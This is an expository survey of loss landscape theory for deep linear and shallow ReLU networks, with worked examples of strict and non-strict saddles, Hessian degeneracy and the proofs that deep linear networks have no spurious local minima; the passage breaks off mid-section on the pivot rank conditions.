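# Critical points of deep linear and ReLU network losses: isolation, degeneracy and structure

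## Critical points, saddles and the two kinds of network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training starts from weights that are usually random and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The standard method is gradient descent. If θ is the list of all the weights and L is the loss function, each step replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives of L and α is a small positive step size.

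A critical point of the loss is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, so a gradient step leaves the parameters unchanged. It may be the best fit the network can reach, or a worse point where training ends or slows down. Much is known about critical points for two families of network. In deep linear networks, almost everything about them is computable. ReLU networks are closer to those used in practice, but their loss is only piecewise smooth.

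### The two networks

A deep linear network of depth H multiplies its input x by H weight matrices in turn, so that its output is W_H···W_1 x. Put the training inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the targets in the columns of Y. The square loss is then

L(W_1, ..., W_H) = ‖W_H···W_1 X − Y‖²,

the sum of squared errors over all examples and output coordinates. (Many papers put a factor ½ in front, which moves no critical point.) The product W_H···W_1, the end-to-end matrix, is a single linear map, so depth adds nothing to what the network can express. A narrow layer even takes something away, because the rank of the product cannot exceed the bottleneck width, the smallest layer width counting input and output.

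Hardly anyone uses deep linear networks for real tasks, but Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) argue in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* that they are still worth studying because their loss is highly non-convex in the weights and their training shows the long plateaus and sudden drops familiar from nonlinear networks. The non-convexity comes entirely from factoring the end-to-end matrix into layers. The square loss is convex as a function of that matrix, and it has a single minimizer, the ordinary least-squares solution, whenever the training inputs span the input space.

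The ReLU network in its simplest form has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + ... + a_k max(0, w_k·x).

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each hidden neuron i has incoming weights w_i and an outgoing weight a_i. Its output is zero when w_i·x is negative and linear in x otherwise. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, show that the square loss has kinks only where some w_i is orthogonal to a training input, which puts the neuron exactly on the boundary between off and linear for that example. These settings have zero volume in parameter space, but training often reaches them, and the gradient may not exist there. Wu and colleagues therefore define a stationary point as one from which the loss has no negative first-order slope in any direction. By this definition, 0 is a stationary point of |x|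 but not of −|x|, even though −|x| has its maximum there. Where the loss is smooth, stationary points are the same as critical points.

### Minima, saddles and the Hessian

A global minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else, and a local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere in some neighbourhood of that point. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. For example, the function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has a global minimum of −32 at x = 2 and a spurious local minimum of −5 at x = −1. At a saddle the gradient is also zero, but the loss takes both higher and lower values arbitrarily close by.

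Critical points are classified mostly by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Otherwise it is non-strict, and finding a way to decrease the loss requires third or higher derivatives. Usage varies slightly. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, count every critical point with a negative eigenvalue as a strict saddle, which includes some local maxima. This causes no problem in their setting because descent should not end at a maximum either.

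Isolation and degeneracy are easy to confuse. A critical point is isolated if some neighbourhood of it contains no other critical point. It is degenerate if its Hessian is singular, meaning that at least one eigenvalue is zero.

| Function | Critical point | Hessian eigenvalues | Type | Isolated? | Degenerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | the origin | 2 and −2 | strict saddle | yes | no |
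| x³ | x = 0 | 0 | non-strict saddle | yes | yes |
| x⁴ | x = 0 | 0 | global minimum | yes | yes |
| x², on the (x, y) plane | every point with x = 0 | 2 and 0 | global minima | no | yes |

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) remark in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* that a non-strict saddle is always degenerate. By definition, its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues were positive, the point would be a local minimum, so at least one is zero.

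### The smallest case, worked in full

Take a two-layer linear network in which every layer has width one, with a single training input 1 and a single target 1. The weight matrices shrink to two numbers, v and w, and the loss (with the factor ½) is

f(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, use this example to build intuition for the general case. The partial derivatives are −w(1 − vw) with respect to v and −v(1 − vw) with respect to w. Both are zero only when vw = 1 or v = w = 0, so the critical points are the two branches of the hyperbola vw = 1 and the origin.

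Differentiating once more gives a Hessian with w² and v² on the diagonal and 2vw − 1 off the diagonal. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are −1, so the eigenvalues are −1, along the direction (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1). Moving a small distance along the first direction lowers the loss, since f(ε, ε) = ½(1 − ε²)², and moving along the second raises it. So the origin is a nondegenerate strict saddle. It is also isolated, since the nearest other critical points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at distance √2.

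On the hyperbola the loss is zero, so every point there is a global minimum. The Hessian has determinant v²w² − 1 = 0, and its eigenvalues are 0 and v² + w². The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (v, −w), which is tangent to the hyperbola. These minima are degenerate, and none is isolated. The curvature across the valley is 2 at (1, 1) and slightly more than 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points.

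This two-parameter loss thus has both an isolated critical point and a continuum of non-isolated ones. The continuum exists because multiplying v by c and dividing w by c leaves the product vw unchanged. ReLU neurons allow the same rescaling for positive c. The origin is the only critical point that this rescaling does not move. As a function of the product z = vw, the loss is ½(1 − z)², which has slope −1 at z = 0, so z = 0 is not a critical point. The origin is critical only because the gradient of vw is zero there. It is therefore a spurious critical point, meaning one that the parameterization creates. This term is unrelated to spurious local minima, which this loss does not have.

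In this example, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, reaches the saddle at the origin only from starting points on the line w = −v. Lejay and colleagues compute that v² − w² stays constant under the flow, so a path that ends at the origin must have v² = w² throughout. On the line v = w the flow moves away from the origin, towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which leaves only the line w = −v, where it moves into the saddle. This line has zero area in the plane, and every other starting point leads to the hyperbola.

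### The Morse lemma

The origin in this example was isolated and nondegenerate, and the first property follows from the second. The tool is the Morse lemma, which Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions*, state for smooth functions of d variables. Near a nondegenerate critical point p there are coordinates u_1, ..., u_d, centred at p, in which the function is exactly f(p) plus or minus the squares of the coordinates:

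f(p) − u_1² − ... − u_ℓ² + u_{ℓ+1}² + ... + u_d².

After a smooth change of coordinates near p, the function is a quadratic bowl, dome or saddle, with no higher-order terms. The number ℓ of minus signs is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at p. In these coordinates the partial derivatives are ±2u_i, which are all zero only at p, so no other critical point lies nearby.

Suppose critical points form a smooth curve through p. The gradient is zero all along the curve, so its rate of change along the curve, which is the Hessian times the tangent vector, is also zero. The Hessian is therefore singular, as on the hyperbola. The converse is false, because x⁴ has a singular Hessian at 0 but no other critical points. A singular Hessian therefore doesn't determine whether a critical point is isolated.

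A Morse function is one whose critical points are all nondegenerate. Network losses typically are not Morse, although every bounded smooth function has Morse functions arbitrarily close to it. Bottman and colleagues report that the loss of a deep nonlinear network without a penalty term generally has families of global minima. A weaker property, Morse–Bott, allows critical points to form smooth manifolds as long as the Hessian is singular only in directions tangent to them. The loss ½(1 − vw)² is Morse–Bott but not Morse. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) identifies symmetry as a natural source of such sets of minimizers. Neither property applies at the kinks of a ReLU loss, where the Hessian does not exist.

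### Why the type of critical point matters

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough fixed step size, has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. For a quadratic function, each step multiplies the component of the displacement from the saddle along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor exceeds 1, so any nonzero component grows. Gradient descent therefore stays near the saddle only if it starts with no component along these eigenvectors, and such starting points form a lower-dimensional set, which has zero volume. For general functions, the same holds close to the saddle, and the starting points that later reach this set also have zero volume.

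Their argument used isolation twice. If saddles are isolated, there are at most countably many, and a countable union of sets of zero volume still has zero volume. This reasoning does not cover a continuum of saddles, which is uncountable. Isolation also helped to show that the iterates converge, together with the assumption that the region below any given loss value is bounded. Even ½(1 − vw)² violates both conditions, because its minima form an unbounded curve.

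Later work has removed most of these assumptions. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, proved saddle avoidance without assuming isolation. They noted that symmetries such as scaling invariance break that assumption in cases of practical interest. They still needed bounded second derivatives, at least on a region that descent never leaves. Musat and Boumal dropped that requirement too, for almost every fixed step size, so their result covers polynomial losses such as those of deep linear networks. For analytic losses, including polynomials, the proof that bounded iterates converge uses an inequality due to Łojasiewicz instead of isolation. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025), which studies a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time, still assumes that strict saddles are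 nondegenerate, and therefore isolated by the Morse lemma.

Even when gradient descent avoids a saddle in the limit, it can take a long time to leave it. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) found well-behaved functions and natural random starts for which plain gradient descent needs exponentially many steps, while a version with small random perturbations needs only polynomially many.

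At non-strict saddles even the limiting guarantee can fail. For x³ with step size 1/3, one step of gradient descent takes x to x − x², and every start between 0 and 1 converges to the saddle at 0, so the set of starts that reach the saddle has positive volume. Some non-strict saddles are still avoided. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg give conditions on the leading higher-order term under which almost no gradient-flow path converges to the saddle, and the origin of the three-weight loss ½(xyz − 1)² satisfies them.

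Escaping a saddle can still take a long time. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks with smooth activations in which r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The time to leave the neighbourhood of the origin grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2 and like ε^−(r−2) for r ≥ 3. Halving ε therefore adds a fixed amount to the escape time when two layers are small, doubles it when three are, and quadruples it when four are. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz saw a similar contrast in a linear network of depth 5 trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Runs that began near a strict saddle left quickly, while those that began near a non-strict one often stayed for many passes through the data on a plateau that an observer could have mistaken for a global minimum.

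ReLU networks can show either behaviour with as few as two neurons. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a two-neuron student on labels generated by a fixed two-neuron teacher, with Gaussian inputs and an angle of at most 90° between the teacher's neurons. Every critical point at which both student neurons are nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Some of these saddles form line segments and so are not isolated, but gradient flow from typical starting points still reaches a global minimum. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) use a linear target a·x instead and find a continuum of non-strict saddles. At each of them, both neurons point in the same direction, either along a or opposite to it, and the network fits the target on one half of the inputs and outputs zero on the other. Gradient descent from a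 poor starting point can stall at these saddles.

Degeneracy also matters at minima, mostly because it affects how fast gradient descent converges. Near the minimum of x², gradient descent shrinks the distance by a constant factor per step, while near that of x⁴ the distance after k steps falls only like 1/√k. Non-isolated minima always have singular Hessians, but Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, showed that gradient descent still converges at the fast rate where the minima satisfy the Morse–Bott property. Proving such rates for a given network requires a good description of the critical set. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this is difficult for deep linear networks with a penalty on the weights, because the critical points generally form connected sets and the distance from a point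 to those sets has no closed formula.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions with several methods, some of which apply more widely than others. For deep linear networks, they use linear algebra to describe the critical points and second derivatives to distinguish strict saddles from non-strict ones. They use symmetry and dimension counts to explain why critical points of both kinds of network often come in continuous families, and perturbation arguments and computer algebra to show which penalties break those families into isolated points. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights, also makes some losses exactly solvable.

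Because ReLU networks have kinks, their losses have to be analysed region by region, with the boundaries treated separately. One can show that such a network has a spurious local minimum by constructing one, or by finding one numerically and certifying it by computer. Evidence about how common such minima are comes from counting the regions of parameter space in which they can occur. Training runs show where gradient descent goes in practice, but a stalled run alone is not enough to tell a minimum from a very flat saddle.

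## Proofs by linear algebra: the critical points of deep linear networks

The square loss of a deep linear network usually has infinitely many critical points, but it takes only finitely many values at them. A short matrix calculation gives these values from the training data. The same calculation is the first step in proving the best-known theorem about these networks, that their square loss has no spurious local minima.

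### The form of a critical point

Let W = W_H···W_1 be the end-to-end matrix of a network with at least two layers, and let Σ_XX = XXᵀ, Σ_YX = YXᵀ, Σ_XY = XYᵀ and Σ_YY = YYᵀ. Suppose the training inputs span the input space, so Σ_XX is invertible. The least-squares solution is then M = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹.

If training could change W directly, the gradient would be G = 2(WΣ_XX − Σ_YX), which is zero only at W = M. But training changes the layers, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to W_i is

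(W_H···W_{i+1})ᵀ G (W_{i−1}···W_1)ᵀ.

At a critical point this is zero for every i. The first and last layers already determine what W looks like.

For the first layer, the condition is (W_H···W_2)ᵀG = 0. Multiplying on the left by W_1ᵀ gives WᵀG = 0, and since Σ_XX is invertible, Wᵀ(W − M) = 0. Every column of W − M is therefore orthogonal to the column space of W. If P is the orthogonal projector onto that column space, then W = PM. The network's output is thus the least-squares prediction projected orthogonally onto a subspace of the output space.

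For the last layer, the same trick gives GWᵀ = 0. Substituting W = PM turns this into

PΣP = ΣP, where Σ = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XY.

The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too, and therefore P and Σ commute. If the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, the subspace is the span of a subset S of the eigenvectors of Σ. Since Σ = (MX)(MX)ᵀ, these eigenvectors are the principal directions of the least-squares predictions, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the targets' total squared length the predictions explain along that direction.

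Expanding the square loss at W = PM gives tr(Σ_YY) − tr(PΣ), or

loss = tr(Σ_YY) − (the sum of the eigenvalues in S).

The number of eigenvectors in S is the rank of W, so it cannot exceed the bottleneck width. Conversely, every set of at most that many eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues comes from some critical point. If U is the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors in S, one such point has U as the first columns of W_H, UᵀM as the first rows of W_1, layers between them that pass these coordinates on unchanged, and zeros for all other weights. Depth does not appear in the formula, so a network with two layers and one with fifty have the same critical values if their bottleneck widths are equal.

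### A 2×2 example

Suppose there are two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then X is the identity, M = Y = [2 1; 1 2] (a semicolon separates rows), and Σ = YYᵀ = [5 4; 4 5]. Σ has eigenvalue 9 with eigenvector u_1 = (1, 1)/√2, and eigenvalue 1 with eigenvector u_2 = (1, −1)/√2. The trace of Σ_YY is 10.

| Eigenvectors in S | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Type, bottleneck width 2 | Type, bottleneck width 1 |
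|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | [0 0; 0 0] | 10 | saddle | saddle |
| u_2 | [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5] | 9 | saddle | saddle |
| u_1 | [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] | 1 | saddle | global minimum |
| u_1 and u_2 | [2 1; 1 2] | 0 | global minimum | out of reach |

The point with loss 9 is a saddle at either width, but the path that lowers the loss depends on the width. Suppose a two-layer network has two hidden neurons, the first with incoming and outgoing weights u_2 and the second with all weights zero. Setting the second neuron's incoming weights to εu_1 does not change the network's output, because its outgoing weights are still zero. If its outgoing weights then become δu_1, the loss is (3 − εδ)², which is below 9 for small positive ε and δ.

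A network with a single hidden neuron has no idle neuron to use, but the outgoing weights of its one neuron can rotate. If they form a unit vector u at angle θ from u_2, and the incoming weights are the matching uᵀM, the loss is 9 − 8 sin²θ, which falls steadily from 9 to 1 as u turns from u_2 to u_1.

Most proofs that deep linear networks have no spurious local minima use one or both of these moves. The hard part is showing that a move is available at every critical point, including those where several layers are idle at once.

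### From two layers to any depth

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, derived this description for networks with two layers, n inputs, n outputs and p hidden neurons, where p is at most n. When both weight matrices have full rank, the critical points are exactly

W_2 = UC and W_1 = C⁻¹UᵀM,

where the columns of U are p eigenvectors of Σ and C is any invertible p × p matrix. The set with the p largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, and every other set gives saddles. With 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 10 hidden neurons, there are 184,756 ways to choose the set, and only one is optimal. Critical points of lower rank are also saddles. The paper's title refers to the case where the targets are the inputs themselves. Then M is the identity, Σ equals Σ_XX, and the best network projects its input onto the first p principal components of the data.

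Baldi and Hornik also stated that the main features of this picture hold with more hidden layers, but they gave no proof. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any depth and any widths. Depth makes the problem harder because a layer with zero weights can cancel the effect of changing another layer. In a network with three layers of width one and all weights zero, changing any one or two of the weights has no effect on the loss. The first and second derivatives are therefore all zero at this point and cannot rule out a minimum there.

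Kawaguchi's proof has two cases, depending on the rank of the product of the middle layers, W_{H−1}···W_2. If this rank equals the smallest hidden width, any critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a global minimum. If the rank is lower at a candidate local minimum, one can raise the rank layer by layer, using arbitrarily small changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. When these changes are small enough, the new point is still a local minimum, so the first case applies to it. Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that neurons switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this randomness makes the network linear again, so we learn little about real ReLU networks from the extension.

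The next few papers simplified the argument and dropped conditions. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, removed the assumption that the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, gave a short proof for networks without a bottleneck, meaning that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

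Suppose the input is the narrowest layer. At a local minimum, the condition for the last layer is G(W_{H−1}···W_1)ᵀ = 0. If the first H − 1 layers lose no information about the input, this forces G = 0. If they do lose information, some direction in a hidden layer carries no signal, and the weights that act on this direction can change without affecting W. Every small change to these weights produces another local minimum, so the gradient conditions hold for a family of weights. Laurent and von Brecht compare the conditions across this family to remove the layers from the condition one by one, until only G = 0 is left. The proof assumes only that the loss is differentiable. If the loss is also convex as a function of W, then G = 0 means that W is a global minimum.

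Zhang (2019), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, extended this idea to networks with a bottleneck. Zhang splits the network at its narrowest layer into A, the product of the layers after the split, and B, the product of those before it. At a local minimum with G ≠ 0, both A and B have the largest rank that the bottleneck allows. Adjusting only the last layer can then produce any small change to A, and adjusting only the first can produce any small change to B. So a spurious local minimum of the deep network would also be a spurious local minimum of the two-layer network AB. Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Critical Points of Neural Networks*, had already shown that two-layer networks have none under the square loss, with no condition on the data or the widths. The theorem for deep linear networks therefore holds for every X and Y.

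| Proof | Depth | Loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | 2 | square | equal numbers of inputs and outputs, at least as many as hidden neurons; Σ_XX and Σ invertible; distinct eigenvalues of Σ |
| Kawaguchi | any | square | Σ_XX and Σ_XY of full rank; no more outputs than inputs; distinct eigenvalues of Σ |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | any | square | X and Y of full row rank |
| Laurent and von Brecht | any | any convex differentiable | no bottleneck |
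| Zhou and Liang | 2 | square | none |
| Zhang | any | square | none |
| Lejay and colleagues | any | square | Σ_XX invertible |

### Descending paths along the thalweg

The most recent proof in the table dates from November 2026. It assumes only that the inputs have full column rank, which is equivalent to Σ_XX being invertible because Lejay and colleagues store each training example as a row. They present this as a minimal assumption, though Zhang's theorem needs none. Their proof adds an explicit path from each saddle to a global minimum, along which the loss falls.

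The proof first replaces the weights with the single matrix W. If the weights are critical and W has rank k, then W is a critical point of the loss restricted to matrices of rank exactly k. Conversely, every such W with k no larger than the bottleneck width comes from at least one critical setting of the weights, by the construction given earlier.

Next, the proof replaces W with a projector. A thalweg is the line that joins the lowest points of a valley floor. Lejay and colleagues define the critical thalweg as the set of matrices W whose loss cannot be lowered by first applying a square matrix B to the inputs, which replaces W with WB. These are exactly the matrices W = PM, where P is the orthogonal projector onto the column space of W. The thalweg therefore contains every critical W, along with many matrices that satisfy the first-layer condition but not the last-layer one. On the thalweg,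 the loss is tr(Σ_YY) − tr(PΣ), so it falls as tr(PΣ) rises. Among projectors of a fixed rank, the critical points of this trace are those that commute with Σ, and its maximum is the sum of the largest eigenvalues of Σ.

The last part of the proof constructs paths of two kinds, which generalize the two moves in the 2×2 example. If S leaves out a large eigenvalue in favour of a smaller one, rotate the chosen eigenvectors towards those with the largest eigenvalues. When an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ turns through an angle θ towards one with eigenvalue λ′, the loss falls by (λ′ − λ) sin²θ, and the rank does not change. If the rank is below the bottleneck width, add a missing eigenvector v gradually, by replacing P with P + t²vvᵀ and letting t grow from 0 to 1. The loss then falls by (2t² − t⁴)λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of v. (Lejay and colleagues give the factor as t², which is correct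 only at the two ends of the path, but the exact factor also increases throughout, so their conclusion stands.)

These are paths of end-to-end matrices, but the theorem is about weights. Lejay and colleagues explain only briefly how to turn a path of matrices into a path of weights, and the details can be filled in as follows. From any starting weights, we can follow a path of constant rank by multiplying the last layer on the left and the first layer on the right by suitable invertible matrices. Raising the rank may first require changing the weights without changing W, so that every layer has an idle neuron. A theorem in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) shows that this is always possible, because the weights that produce W form a connected set when the rank of W is below the bottleneck width. The loss may therefore stay constant at the start of the resulting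 path before it decreases.

### Two reasons for the absence of bad minima

Trager and colleagues explain the theorem geometrically. The loss is a composition of two maps, one from the weights to W and one from W to a number. A critical point of the loss is *pure* if W is a critical point of the second map restricted to the matrices the network can express. Otherwise it is *spurious*, like the origin of the two-weight loss ½(1 − vw)².

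The classification depends on the architecture as well as on W. In the 2×2 example, a network with bottleneck width 2 can express every 2×2 matrix, and M is the only critical point of the square loss on this set, so the saddles with losses 10, 9 and 1 are all spurious. With bottleneck width 1, the network can express only matrices of rank at most one. The matrices with losses 9 and 1 are critical points of the loss on this smaller set, so they become pure. The zero matrix remains spurious because a pure critical point must be a smooth point of the set, and this set has a sharp point at zero, like the tip of a cone.

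If a critical point is pure, every setting of the weights that gives the same W is also critical. Spurious critical points lack this property, and Trager and colleagues use this to show that many of them are saddles. They prove that if the rank of W is below the bottleneck width and G ≠ 0, then arbitrarily close to the given weights there are weights that give the same W but are not critical. The given weights therefore cannot be a local minimum, because nearby weights with the same loss would also be local minima and hence critical. It follows that for a smooth convex loss, any local minimum that is not global must be a pure critical point. Whether the network has bad minima thus depends only on the loss as a function on the set of matrices the network can express.

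Without a bottleneck, a deep linear network can represent every matrix of the right size. Every local minimum of a convex function on the set of all such matrices is global, so for any smooth convex loss, every local minimum in the network's weights is global too.

With a bottleneck of width r, the set consists of the matrices of rank at most r. It is not convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, and a convex loss can have several separate minima on it. The square loss does not, because of a special property of Euclidean distance. Up to a constant, ‖WX − Y‖² is the squared distance from WΣ_XX^{1/2} to a fixed matrix, and multiplying by the invertible matrix Σ_XX^{1/2} does not change the rank of W. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the matrix of rank at most r nearest to that fixed matrix, which the Eckart–Young theorem solves.

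Trager and colleagues prove an extended version of that theorem. They assume that the fixed matrix has m singular values (square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ, when there are at least as many inputs as outputs), all positive and distinct. The distance then has exactly "m choose r" critical points among the matrices of rank r, one for each way of keeping r singular values and setting the others to zero. Only one of them is a local minimum. Each of the others has as many independent downhill directions as there are pairs of singular values in which the smaller is kept and the larger is set to zero.

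This count refines a remark by Baldi (1989), in *Linear learning*, that lower saddles are harder to escape because they have fewer directions of escape. The remark describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. For example, suppose that Σ has eigenvalues 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 and that the bottleneck width is 2. The saddle that keeps 10 and 0.5 has a lower loss than the one that keeps 3 and 2, but it has three downhill directions instead of two.

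### Other losses

The square loss becomes unsafe at a bottleneck as soon as the errors carry unequal weights. Take a network with two inputs, two outputs and bottleneck width 1, and the loss

(W_11 − 1)² + (W_22 − ½)² + 3(W_12² + W_21²).

This is the square loss for training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets (1, 0) and (0, ½), except that two of the four errors count three times. It is smooth and convex in W. At W = [0 0; 0 ½] the loss is 1. Nearby matrices of rank one must satisfy W_11 = W_12W_21/W_22, so to second order their loss is

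1 + 3(W_12² + W_21²) − 4W_12W_21 + (W_22 − ½)²,

which is never below 1. The point is therefore a local minimum, but the matrix [1 0; 0 0] has a loss of only ¼. If the factor 3 is replaced by 1, the same expression falls below 1 when W_12 and W_21 are equal and nonzero, and the point is a saddle, as the theorem requires.

Trager and colleagues tested how common such minima are for 3×3 matrices of rank one. The ordinary square loss almost always has three critical points, one of which is a minimum. They applied a random linear change of coordinates to the nine matrix entries, which amounts to weighting and mixing the errors at random, and computed the critical points numerically. In 2,000 trials they found between 3 and 13 real critical points, and 1,403 trials (70%) had more than one local minimum. The trials used random integers between −10 and 10, so the 70% rate does not carry over to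 losses used in practice. But the results show that the square loss, which has no local minima at a bottleneck that aren't global, is an exception among quadratic losses.

Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct labels. This loss is convex and differentiable, so Laurent and von Brecht's theorem covers it as long as every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. The theorem doesn't cover networks with a narrower hidden layer, but Zhang's reduction does, so studying the two-layer case is enough for any convex differentiable loss. Zhang leaves open which losses other than the square loss have no spurious local minima.

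Trager and colleagues show that if a network has a single output and the loss is smooth and convex, every critical point is either a global minimum or has W = 0.

Differentiability is necessary even without a bottleneck. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, in which W is a vector (x, y) and the loss is |x| + max(0, 1 − y) − 1. The global minimum is −1, reached when x = 0 and y ≥ 1. At W_1 = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0), the loss is 0. If W_1 changes to a small number w and W_2 to (a, b), with a near 1 and b near 0, the loss becomes |aw| − bw. This is never negative because |b| is smaller than |a|, so the point is a spurious local minimum. Near this point, any increase in y comes with a larger increase in |x|. Because |x| has a kink at zero, that increase raises the loss by more than the increase in y lowers it.

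### From the end-to-end matrix back to the weights

These results describe W precisely, but W alone does not determine whether the weights are critical. For a network with three layers of width one, the loss (1 − xyz)² has critical points with xyz = 0 exactly where at least two of the three weights are zero. The weights (1, 0, 1) also have product zero, but the gradient is nonzero there. The entry "S is empty" in the list of critical values therefore corresponds only to the three coordinate axes, which lie within the three planes where xyz = 0.

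For two layers, Zhou and Liang give a complete formula for the weights at critical points. It extends Baldi and Hornik's formula by adding a term for the incoming weights of idle neurons, which must satisfy one equation to keep the gradient zero. It also covers repeated eigenvalues of Σ. The critical point may then use any subspace of the repeated eigenvalue's eigenspace, and the loss depends only on the subspace's dimension.

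For deeper networks, Zhou and Liang apply the formula recursively. They treat W_H···W_2 as one matrix to find the form of W_1, then treat W_1X as the new input data to find the form of W_2, and so on. Each stage has its own version of Σ, which depends on the layers already found, and the forms from different stages must multiply together consistently. The resulting conditions are necessary and sufficient, but one cannot construct a critical point by choosing the quantities in them freely. Zhou and Liang also could not prove the deep theorem with this recursion, because they could not find a direction of descent at critical points where the upper layers are already optimal for the fixed lower layers. Zhang's argument later covered this case.

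As of November 2026, Lejay and colleagues still list a closed formula for all critical weights of the unpenalized loss as an open problem. This gap matters because critical weights with the same W can have different Hessians. In the example above, every point on the three axes is a strict saddle except the origin, which is a non-strict saddle.

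## Proofs from second derivatives: which saddles curve downhill

In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour and colleagues give an exact rule for telling strict saddles from non-strict ones. The rule classifies any critical point by the ranks of certain products of its weight matrices, so there is no need to compute the Hessian.

### Three weights in a row

Take the network with three layers of width one again. With the factor ½, its loss is

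f(w_1, w_2, w_3) = ½(1 − w_1w_2w_3)².

Its critical set consists of the three coordinate axes and the surface w_1w_2w_3 = 1.

The loss is zero on the surface, so every point there is a global minimum. The surface has four separate sheets, because either none or exactly two of the weights are negative. The Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, 1/w_1² + 1/w_2² + 1/w_3², and two zero eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors are tangent to the surface.

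At a point (a, 0, 0) on the first axis, the loss is ½. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one in w_2 and w_3, which is −a, so the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0. The point is a strict saddle unless a = 0. For positive a, the loss falls when w_2 and w_3 grow together, since f(a, ε, ε) = ½(1 − aε²)² ≈ ½ − aε². The curvature becomes arbitrarily weak as a approaches 0.

At the origin, all second derivatives are zero. Descent appears only at third order, where f(ε, ε, ε) ≈ ½ − ε³ is below ½ for small positive ε and above it for small negative ε. The origin is therefore a non-strict saddle. It is also degenerate and not isolated, unlike the origin in the two-weight loss ½(1 − vw)², because three lines of critical points meet at it.

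At (a, 0, 0), two zero weights block the signal, and changing both lets it through. At the origin, three zero weights block it, so changing only two has no effect. Matrices are more complicated because a layer can pass some directions and block others.

### Changing two layers at a time

Replace each layer W_i with W_i + tV_i, where the V_i are any matrices of the right sizes. At a critical point, the loss has no term proportional to t. The coefficient of t² has two parts. One is ‖DX‖², where D is the first-order change in W, and it is never negative. The other is a sum over all pairs of layers i > j of

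tr(V_i · W_{i−1}···W_{j+1} · V_j · W_{j−1}···W_1 Gᵀ W_H···W_{i+1}),

where G is again the gradient with respect to W. Any negative curvature must come from this second part, and so from changing two layers together.

Achour and colleagues call a pair of layers (i, j) with i > j a *pivot*. Each pivot has two *complementary blocks*, which are the products between V_i and V_j in the trace, with Σ_XY in place of Gᵀ:

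- the inner block, W_{i−1}···W_{j+1};
- the outer block, W_{j−1}···W_1 Σ_XY W_H···W_{i+1}.

If the matrices W_H, ..., W_1 and Σ_XY are arranged in a ring, removing W_i and W_j leaves two arcs. Each block is the product of the matrices along one arc, or the identity if the arc contains no matrices.

Let r be the rank of W. At a critical point, both blocks of each pivot have rank at least r. A pivot is *tightened* if at least one of its blocks has rank exactly r, and a critical point is tightened if all its pivots are.

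In suitable coordinates for the hidden layers, each layer splits into r channels that carry W and an idle part Z_i that acts on the remaining directions. The rank of the inner block is r plus the rank of Z_{i−1}···Z_{j+1}, so a rank above r means that the idle parts of the layers between j and i can pass a signal. If the outer block also has rank above r, the idle parts of the other layers connect to a part of the targets that the network has not yet fitted, and changing layers i and j completes a path for that part.

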